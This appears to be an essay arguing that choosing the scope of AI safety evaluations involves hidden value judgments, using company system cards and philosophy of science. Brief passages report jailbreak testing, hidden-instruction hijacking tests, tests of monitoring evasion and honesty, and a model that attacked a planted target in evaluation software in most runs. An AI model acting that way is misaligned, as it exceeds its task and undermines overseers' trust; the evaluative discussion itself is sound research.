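# Scoping decisions in AI evaluations as hidden value judgments

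## What the scope of an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's behavior or abilities, run to support a claim about the system, such as that a chatbot rarely helps people build weapons. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model, and so do government institutes, academics and specialist firms. A chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude will take questions on almost any subject, in dozens of languages, from almost anyone, so nobody can test everything it might do. Every evaluation therefore has a scope, which is the set of harms, languages, people, system versions and settings it covers. The people who choose the scope are limited by their budgets and by what they know how to measure. They may also be making a value judgment, a judgment about what is good, bad or important, which test data alone cannot settle. Readers often take the published result as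 a statement about safety in general.

The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how companies and others test large AI models, describes a narrow usage that covers only tests of the model and its outputs, and a broad one that also covers studies of the model's effects on users and society. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes "model" evaluations, which test whether a system can produce a certain output, from "contextual" evaluations, which test whether having the system changes what a person can do. An uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model, is a contextual evaluation.

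### From a harm to a percentage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a typical AI evaluation, which tests how the model answers harmful requests. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one language model and differ only in their safeguards, which are protections around the model such as filters, monitoring and safety instructions. A test like this has seven steps, and someone can narrow its scope at each one.

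Scoping an evaluation begins with choosing a harm. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas based on its Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. A policy area is too vague to test directly, so evaluators have to narrow it. CSET describes going from an overall concern to an outcome, and then to something measurable. If the concern is that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon, one relevant outcome is that the model gives sound laboratory protocols, which evaluators can check with a set of biology questions. Another is that it helps someone plan an attack, which they can check by comparing how long people take to plan with and without the model. Either test could be labeled "biological risk," but the biology questions alone don't measure whether the model helps with planning.

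Next, the evaluators write or collect the test items. Some of Anthropic's items are single requests. For longer conversations, the company's policy experts specify a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. A new test on influence operations has sixteen such scenarios with ten conversations each. OpenAI built many of the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from difficult conversations in real use of its products, focusing on cases that its existing models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a set will include many problems that users have already run into, but probably few harms that nobody has tried yet.

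The third step is to choose which version of the system to test. Developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and may keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which evaluators use to find out what the model could do if it did not refuse.

Evaluators then choose the conditions for running the test. Anthropic first ran its harmful requests through the API, the interface that programmers use, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user writes anything). The model gave harmless answers about 95% of the time. When Anthropic ran the requests again on the consumer site claude.ai, with a nearly final system prompt, the rate was 99.5%. Evaluators also choose how long the model may reason before it answers. For an August update to its earlier model GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that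 matches the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit.

The number of attempts matters too. In one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks. If each attack independently works with probability *p*, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that gives way to 1% of attacks would fail about 63% of the time against an attacker with a hundred tries.

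A person, or more often another model, grades the answers, and the grading rules determine what counts as harm. Anthropic describes its grading of single requests as deliberately conservative. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. The grading flags this kind of procedural detail even when the answer discourages drug use. A grader who put more weight on harm reduction might have passed the answer.

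The sixth step turns the grades into a number. For single requests, Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which the model gave no harmful help. For long conversations, it reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. For its simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI instead reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policies. A conversation with one bad reply out of twenty would be 95% compliant by OpenAI's measure but a failure by Anthropic's.

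Finally, the developer decides what to publish, and an overall rate can hide a large drop in one area. If 16 policy areas counted equally and the rate in one fell from 100% to 70%, the overall rate would drop by less than two points. Something close to this happened with Fable 5.1, where most of the gap of nearly two points to the previous model came from a single area, illegal substances. Readers know this because Anthropic explained it in the text beneath the overall rates.

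### Four choices

The scope of an AI evaluation consists of four groups of decisions: which harms to include, which languages, which people, and which version of the system to test in which setting. An evaluator can change any of these without changing the others.

The harms an evaluation covers are the easiest part of its scope to see, since tests are usually named after them. The languages it covers tend to be listed in a sentence of the method section. Anthropic's test set of harmful requests, for example, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

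The people in an evaluation's scope are harder to spot because they have several roles. They may be users whom a developer wants to protect, as in OpenAI's tests for users under 18, which cover six categories including eating disorders and emotional reliance. They may also be the attackers in a threat model, which is the list of harms, actors and routes to harm that a test assumes. Anthropic's first threat model for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The scope also includes any experts whose scores serve as the standard for comparison and any groups about whom a model might repeat stereotypes.

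Version and setting belong together because what a user encounters depends on both. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested several variants of one OpenAI model on requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. An early variant with its biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, while the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the filters. A claim that the model refuses such requests would therefore have been true of some variants and false of others.

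The options within the four choices also multiply. Sixteen policy areas, seven languages and two settings make 224 combinations, and an eighth language would add 32. This growth is a good part of the case for seeing scope as a matter of cost.

### Scope, validity and thresholds

Critics of an evaluation may be objecting to its scope or to something else, such as its validity or its threshold. Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A threshold is the score at which somebody treats a result as acceptable or alarming. One biological test in Anthropic's card illustrates all three. The test, which SecureBio developed, asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and still get past manufacturers' screening. Its scope includes ten pathogens. The threshold for "low concern" is that the model meets all five grading criteria for all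 ten pathogens with at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 managed this for one pathogen. Anthropic increasingly doubts the test's validity, meaning whether the scores indicate that the designs would work biologically. The grading can reject sound approaches and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Because of this doubt, the company plans to drop the test from future cards, which would change their scope.

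Nearly every safety test is open to some doubt of this kind because, as CSET points out, evaluators measure proxies. For example, they don't carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps. Evaluators can sometimes correct a proxy. OpenAI found that long answers can earn extra points on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical usefulness for clinicians, so it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The correction didn't change the scope of the evaluation, since the same model was still asked the same questions.

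Thresholds can be precise and still rest on convention. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic calls a score above 0.80 notable. The threshold that matters more to the company's decisions, for help with novel weapons, has no number. A model crosses it if it could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model had not crossed this threshold but wanted to know what higher test result would have counted as crossing it. Widening the evaluation's scope, even by fifty pathogens, would not answer his question, because the threshold would still not be defined in numbers.

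### Where the scope appears in writing

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the original format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to release each machine learning model with a short document that states its intended uses and reports its performance separately for different groups of people, for instance by age or skin type.

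The card builds on a company safety framework, which sets out in advance the catastrophic risks that the company will test for and the thresholds that matter. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such a framework fixes part of the scope before a model exists, but it leaves room for discretion. Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The company also publishes a periodic report on all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on considerations outside the scope of its analysis of misaligned AI, which few documents in this field have.

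Most of the tests in a system card are first-party, meaning the developer ran them. Third-party reports come from outside testers and tend to be narrower and more explicit about their limits. SecureBio's report, for example, covers only biology. It states that the testers got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the public release, and that SecureBio kept control of its methods.

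An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. For example, an audit might check whether hiring software disadvantages women. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, people dispute the meaning of "audit" as much as they do "evaluation." When the institute interviewed experts in early 2024, testing of large models was voluntary and companies could choose which evaluations to run. Laws have since added some duties.

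### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Each card covers dozens of tests, but the companies sort the tests differently.

| Subject | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks under the company's framework | Sections 2 and 3, near the front | Section 10, after all the other tests |
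| Harmful requests | Section 4 | Sections 4 and 5 |
| Children and teenagers | Mainly sexual abuse and exploitation of children (in section 4) | Teenagers as users (in section 4) |
| Political bias and elections | In section 4 | No heading in sections 1 to 9 |
| Hijacking of the model by hidden instructions | In section 5 | In section 5 |
| Whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest about its work | Section 6 | Section 8 |
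| Whether the model can evade monitoring | In section 6 | Section 9 |
| Factual errors | In section 6 | Section 7 |
| Medical questions | In section 8, as a capability | Section 6 |
| Welfare of the model itself | Section 7 | No heading in sections 1 to 9 |

The row on children shows that evaluations with the same label can differ in scope. Anthropic allows only adults to use claude.ai, and its child safety tests mostly measure whether the model would help someone who wants to harm a child. OpenAI has teenage users, and its tests for under-18s measure how the model treats those users, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

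Topics also get uneven amounts of space. In Anthropic's card, the section on alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, fills 49 pages and model welfare fills 27, while bias and integrity get seven and child safety about two. Page counts are a rough measure, since a company can report a mature test in one table and may need ten pages to explain a new one. But they give some idea of what Anthropic thought needed explaining.

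A card can change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected Astra's health scores, added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and attached appendices on two smaller models and a new product.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its models on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of the accompanying card follows much the same order of sections, from catastrophic risks through cybersecurity and harmful requests to alignment. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, OpenAI moved its assessment of catastrophic risks from the back of the document to near the front.

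## Why choosing a scope is a value judgment

The argument that scoping involves value judgments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can test a general-purpose AI system for every harm, in every language, for every group of people and in every setting.
2. The results of a test do not show how much the untested harms matter.
3. Other facts, such as the cost of each test, do not settle which tests to run.
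4. So the choice of tests rests partly on a ranking of harms and of the people who might suffer them.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that value judgments shape benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI models. The number of possible tasks is extremely large and perhaps infinite, so someone has to choose, and the choice reflects which abilities that person thinks are worth encouraging. The paper draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that scientists with limited resources have to decide which facts are significant enough to look for.

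Premise 1 would be false if one harm could stand in for all the others. According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), toxicologists throughout the 1970s and most of the 1980s regarded cancer as the "most sensitive endpoint" for any chemical, meaning that a limit strict enough to prevent cancer would prevent the other toxic effects too. Chatbots have no known equivalent. If Anthropic had left out its questions about illegal substances, for example, it would have missed most of the drop in Fable 5.1's overall rate.

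Premise 2 depends on tests being unable to measure importance. A test can measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and usage records can show how often people ask for them, but neither measures how bad a harmful answer is.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. It would be false if cost, ease of measurement and expert estimates of severity led evaluators to the same tests regardless of what they cared about. The premise would still apply if evaluators chose harms at random, because someone would have to list the harms to draw from and decide that each deserved an equal chance.

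Leaving a harm out has the same effect on an overall score as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose model A gives harmless answers to 99% of requests about weapons and 90% of requests about self-harm, while model B scores 95% and 97%. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, 96% to 94.5%. If weapons count three times as much as self-harm, A leads, 96.75% to 95.5%. If the evaluators never test self-harm, A leads by four points, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

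### Rudner, Douglas and inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated the related question of whether moral and political values have any place in scientific reasoning. According to the value-free ideal, scientists may be guided by "epistemic" values such as accuracy and simplicity when they draw a conclusion from evidence, but not by their other values.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, attacked this ideal but set aside an argument similar to the one about scope. Others had already argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they select one research problem over another. Defenders of the ideal replied that this choice comes before the science begins and is no part of its method. The reply did not fully satisfy Rudner, but he found the original argument "utterly too frail" and looked for a stronger one.

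Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, an inspector should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical tests involve the same decision. A scientist who uses the common 5% significance level accepts a false alarm in one out of twenty tests where there is no real effect.

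The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas extended it from the final conclusion to the earlier steps of choosing a method, classifying the data and interpreting the results. Her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study published in 1978, Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumors. Other pathologists re-read the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Among the 50 females on the middle dose, the Dow toxicologists found tumors in 20, the 1980 reviewers in 27 and the 1990 reviewers in 9. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. The state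 of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

A pathologist who treats every doubtful slide as non-cancerous raises the risk of weak regulation and damage to public health, while treating them all as cancerous raises the risk of needless costs to industry. The slides don't show which mistake is worse. People who grade a chatbot's answers face the same problem in borderline cases, such as the answer in Anthropic's test that explained how to make a drug injection safer.

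### Replies from defenders of value-free science

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The hypothesis is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but a probability high enough to justify giving it to the monkeys might be too low to justify giving it to the children. The scientist therefore cannot tell from the hypothesis alone how bad a mistake would be.

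Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, which can also be wrong. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, adds that scientists themselves often have to act on hypotheses. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists had to decide whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When they first discussed it, none put the probability above about one in three million. A risk that small would have been acceptable in other experiments, but not in one that might destroy the Earth. Rudner had wondered in 1953 what probability of safety these physicists had required.

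Rules for drawing conclusions from evidence do not determine which evidence to collect. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that scientists commit themselves to shared rules of this kind, and that someone who follows them needs no further value judgments to decide which hypotheses to accept. His argument works best in a field with settled rules, and AI evaluation has few.

Gregor Betz, a more recent defender of the ideal, proposes that scientists hedge their claims until little risk of error remains. In *For Values in Science*, a review of recent defenses, Brown objects that hedging makes claims less useful. For example, an evaluator could say that a model gave harmless answers to 95% of a certain set of requests, in seven languages, through the API and without a system prompt. This is very likely true, but it doesn't much help a school in Brazil that wants to know whether its pupils can use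 the product. How far to hedge depends on what the audience needs and how much a mistake would harm them, so it is also a value judgment. Steele similarly concludes, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments, though she thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument.

Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that the value-free ideal is untenable. But in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that the inductive risk argument adds nothing to the familiar point that scientists can be wrong. They also argue that scientists have good epistemic reasons for their standards of evidence, and that bringing in social values would make scientific disagreements harder to resolve.

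The argument about scope does not depend on who is right in this debate. A scientist who follows Jeffrey still has to choose which hypotheses to assign probabilities to, and one who follows Betz still has to choose what to make hedged claims about.

### What the value-free ideal allows

Defenders of value-free science have always accepted that values influence what scientists study. Douglas writes in *Values in Science*, a handbook chapter on the history of the ideal, that philosophers of science never contested this. Hoyningen-Huene goes further and says that a choice of topic is neither objective nor non-objective. People choose topics out of curiosity or moral commitment, but also because of funding, pressure from superiors or laziness, and none of this makes their findings less objective.

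An evaluation can therefore have a narrow scope and still be sound. SecureBio tests only for biological risks, and its results are no less accurate for that. The scope becomes a problem when someone concludes from "the model did well on these tests" that "the model is safe." The second claim covers harms that nobody tested, so the evaluators' choice of topic becomes part of the method for establishing a broader claim, and Douglas's argument about inductive risk applies to methods. If the broader claim is wrong, the people exposed to the untested harms bear the consequences.

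A reader who takes test results as evidence of safety in general is relying on the evaluators' choice of problems as well as on their data. This answers Rudner's worry that an argument from the choice of problems is too weak, although such an argument can't show that the results themselves are biased.

Scoping choices can mislead together even when each one is blameless, as Hoyningen-Huene shows with an example from the writing of history. For much of the 19th century, historians concentrated on politicians, diplomats and wars. Each study might have been as objective as possible, but together they gave a lopsided picture of the past, and no single historian was responsible for it. The same could happen if a dozen evaluators each had good reasons to test for the same few harms. A reader who saw twelve reassuring reports might wrongly think the model had been tested broadly.

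Hoyningen-Huene does consider it impermissible to choose a method because it cannot detect an effect one wants to suppress. An evaluator can permissibly leave out self-harm for lack of expertise, but not because an earlier version of the model did badly on it, even if the published report is the same in both cases.

### "Safe" as a description and a verdict

The word "safe" itself makes it easy to slide from a test result to a general claim. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of "open-minded," which describes how someone tends to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Their main case is intelligence, but safety fits the definition too. Someone who calls a chatbot safe is describing how it behaves and also judging its remaining risks acceptable.

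Researchers sometimes try to remove value judgments by replacing a thick concept with a technical one. For example, some intelligence researchers study a statistical factor called *g*, which captures how much people's scores on different mental tasks rise and fall together. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that values still influence which tasks go into the tests and what researchers want the scores to predict. The harmless response rate is a similar technical substitute, and values likewise influence the choice of requests and grading rules it depends on.

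Some benchmark designers acknowledge that choosing a scope is a value judgment. HELM, which reports several measures for each of many uses of language models, describes its selection as incomplete and open to revision, and treats the choice of tasks as a question of what matters to society. SuperGLUE, an earlier benchmark from another group, averages a model's scores on eight tasks and was presented as a measure of progress toward general-purpose language understanding in English. HELM's selection is no more neutral than SuperGLUE's, but its users can more easily see what they might disagree with.

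AI researchers also disagree about which harms the word "safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three views. The broadest view includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and invasions of privacy. A narrower view limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. A third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in engineered systems such as machinery. This view leaves out philosophical work and much policy work.

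Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest view. Their main practical reason is that a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult. They also point out that different harms can have a common cause, as when a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what is in its training data. And they worry that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They answer the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that work on catastrophes would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, but would not get priority automatically.

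To judge every project by how much harm it prevents, evaluators need some way to compare a slightly lower chance of a pandemic with a large reduction in biased hiring. Broadening the definition of safety adds more harms to compare without ranking them.

The list of harms that count as safety problems is still changing. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) proposes adding psychological harms to the physical ones that safety engineers traditionally address, partly because of the experience with social media. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety frameworks cover emotional harms narrowly or not at all. Its concern is with harms that build up over time, such as damage to people's relationships or their sense of who they are. A company that tested its model for everything on one of these lists could truthfully call it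 safe in that sense, and someone with a different list could reasonably disagree.

### Three senses of "hidden"

A value judgment in a scoping decision can be hidden in three ways.

Evaluators may not disclose in their report that they left something out. A reader who sees scores for ten harms may then not think about the harms that weren't tested.

The choice of scope may be *unexplained*, when the report states the scope but gives no reason for it. For example, a report may list its test languages without saying why the evaluators chose them. Readers can see that some languages are missing, but they cannot tell whether the evaluators thought those languages unimportant, had no translators for them, or expected the same results.

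Finally, evaluators may *inherit* a scope by reusing an earlier one out of habit, without making a decision. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) describes a hospital technician who prepares blood test results with standard devices and procedures. Every procedure strikes some balance between false alarms and missed diagnoses, but the technician may know nothing about it, so it would be odd to say that the results reflect the technician's values. They may instead reflect the values of an institution, or of experts who set the standard long ago. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for values that persist in this way. Sometimes the balance reflects nobody's values, because someone under market pressure set it hastily and others copied it until it became standard.

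An inherited scope still needs a value judgment to justify it, even if nobody made one when adopting it. An evaluator who copies last year's list of harms may not have thought about values at all, but anyone defending the list has to say why these harms matter more than the ones it omits. Magnus makes a similar distinction about beliefs, separating how people form a belief from what would make it responsible to hold. Rudner also said that his argument concerned the logic of accepting a hypothesis, and that only psychology and sociology could establish what scientists actually think about when they accept one.

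The remedies also differ. Publishing a list of exclusions would address undisclosed choices, but evaluators would also have to give reasons for unexplained choices and periodically review inherited ones. Magnus does not think they should review everything constantly, because an institution that kept reopening all its practices would not function. Some reuse is also valuable because evaluators can only compare this year's model with last year's if they run the same tests.

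### Cost, measurability and expert judgment

Many evaluators would object that choosing a scope is an ordinary technical problem. They test what they can afford and know how to measure, starting with whatever experts consider most severe. On this view, premise 3 is false because these facts determine the scope and the evaluators' own values hardly matter.

Cost explains a lot about scope, but a budget limits how many tests evaluators can run without determining which ones. In the dioxin case, researchers could have reduced the risk of both kinds of error by using more animals, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. AI evaluators face similar limits when they hire specialists or run trials with human participants. If two tests cost the same and there is money for only one, evaluators must choose between them on other grounds. They could always run the cheapest tests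 first, but to defend that rule they would have to argue that the expensive tests are not worth the extra money, which depends on how much the harms matter.

Evaluators may often choose a scope because it is convenient. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a critique that the designers of SuperGLUE and similar benchmarks seem to have picked tasks mainly because they were easily available. Interviews with developers can help show how often this happens. When it does, the evaluators have not ranked the harms, and it would be unfair to accuse them of secretly caring less about some people. But they still lack a justification for treating the convenient tests as evidence of safety in general.

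The difficulty of measuring a harm is a stronger reason to leave it out of a test. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) notes that some harms are harder than others to turn into something measurable. Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harms, such as the ways AI can reinforce existing inequalities, out of safety assessments because current safety methods cannot deal with them. This is a good reason, because a test that produces a reassuring but meaningless number can be worse than no test. But a harm that is hard to measure isn't necessarily small, and people who leave it out and then make a general claim of safety treat it as if it were.

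What evaluators can measure also depends on what measurement work people have funded in the past. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe how popular benchmarks attract money and effort to the models that do well on them, which makes the alternatives look worse. Something similar probably happens with harms. Once a harm has a good test, it is easy to include in the next evaluation, while a harm that nobody has worked on remains hard to include.

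Measurability alone does not explain the scopes that companies choose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on existing systems than on future ones. If ease of measurement decided everything, companies would mostly test for common harms. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI put a great deal of work into catastrophic risks, which they can measure only through proxies. Anthropic ran its test of DNA designs although it doubted the test's validity, presumably because the harm would be so severe. Its plan to drop the test shows that measurability matters too, but the company evidently weighs it against importance.

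That leaves expert estimates of severity. Experts can settle a good deal, especially when they compare harms of the same kind. If one pathogen spreads faster, kills more of the people it infects and is easier to make than another, almost everyone will agree to test for it first. That choice still depends on the value judgment that more deaths are worse than fewer, but nobody disputes it.

Different kinds of harm are harder to compare. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* points out that the severity of a harm can depend on how vulnerable the affected people are and how much control they have over the system. An expert who estimates the severity of bad medical advice therefore has to make assumptions about who receives it. The estimates also come in different units. Suppose experts agree that a model adds a yearly chance of one in a thousand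 of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year, and that its bad advice will make 1,000 people seriously depressed each year. If the evaluators can run only one test, and each test would prevent the same share of the harm it targets, they should test for the attack if they consider a death more than 100 times as bad as a serious depression, and for the bad advice otherwise. Better forecasts could change these numbers, but the evaluators would still have to decide how many cases of depression are as bad as one death.

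## Which harms are tested

Companies put together a list of harms to test from their rules for users, their frameworks for catastrophic risks, the law, and past incidents. They don't usually weigh these harms against each other explicitly, by asking, for example, how many cases of depression are as bad as one death. But each source favors some kinds of harm over others.

### Where the lists come from

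The list of everyday harms starts with a company's own rules, such as the Usage Policy behind Anthropic's 16 areas of harmful requests or the safety policies OpenAI checks answers against. Tests based on a usage policy mostly feature a user who wants something forbidden. But many harms, such as repeating a stereotype, inventing a medical fact or encouraging a delusion, can occur without anyone breaking a rule. Companies need separate tests for these harms, and someone has to think of them. For stereotypes, Anthropic uses a public benchmark with questions like which of two book club organizers was forgetful, the 78-year-old or the 22-year-old. The right answer is "unknown" unless the question gives more information.

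Catastrophic harms come from the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
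4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Only the third criterion concerns the size of the harm. Under the second, a harm as bad as any on the list can be left off because there is no test for it. Nuclear weapons are in a lower tier of "Research Categories," for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU, gives as a reason that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be worse, and it uses the results as indicators for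 both.

The law can add harms to a company's list and lower the bar for including them. The risks covered by OpenAI's governance framework include contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this threshold but fall far short of the "thousands" in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses both thresholds, and both are value judgments. It says it set the higher one so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

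Incidents can lead developers to test for harms that nobody had prioritized. In 2026, OpenAI had a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and centered on difficult exercises from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model very hard ExploitGym problems and plants an easier target in the surrounding test software. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI notes that this is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

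Developers also drop tests from their lists, often because models have become too good at them. OpenAI retired two tests of hidden instructions from Astra's card for this reason but kept others for the same harm. Sometimes a whole category disappears. In October 2025, OpenAI's table of difficult conversations had a row for personal data, but the nine categories in the corresponding table of its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 don't include it.

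### The lists of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on which catastrophes to test for. The cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra both cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The companies differ in how they classify misaligned AI. Anthropic treats it as a separate catastrophic risk and raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" in its September card. OpenAI ran many tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, but reported them separately from the card's three tracked categories.

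They differ more in how they divide up everyday harms. Anthropic tests harmful requests in separate areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating, targeted violence, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. The nine categories in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 are violent illicit behavior, nonviolent illicit behavior, harassment, extremism, hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI used the same type of test for Astra. OpenAI's category of nonviolent illicit behavior presumably includes both fraud and drug dealing. If a model became much worse at handling requests about drugs alone, the drop would be easier to see in Anthropic's results by area than in such a broad category.

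A list of harms also doesn't show how thoroughly a company tests each one. Anthropic tests political bias with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and election-related misuse with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. For longer conversations about disordered eating, it relies on its policy experts to read transcripts and publishes no score. The experts noticed, for example, that the model had become more willing to comment on a user's health after seeing photos of their body, a useful finding that someone who reads only the tables would miss.

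Both companies also count unnecessary refusals as a fault. If a company tested only harmful requests, a model that refused everything could get a perfect score. In Anthropic's main test, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when run without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. The test results also can't determine how many unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

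### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what companies leave out. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. Each report was scored on seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. A vague statement such as "we check for bias" earned 1, and a benchmark score with little explanation earned 2.

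First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. Among the 16 developers the researchers compared in detail, Google had the highest average at 1.30. OpenAI averaged 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. The table shows the averages for developers' release reports in four quarters.

| Social impact | Q3 2022 (4 models) | Q1 2024 (18 models) | Q2 2025 (22 models) | Q3 2025 (11 models) |
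|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.50 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Environmental costs | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Financial costs | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
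| Average | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The second-to-last row concerns the people who label training data and review disturbing content. Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%) mentioned their working conditions. Outsiders hardly covered the subject either, since they would need the developers to disclose who did the work and where. Anthropic's September 2026 card still has only one paragraph on these workers, in which the company says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay but does not disclose any wages.

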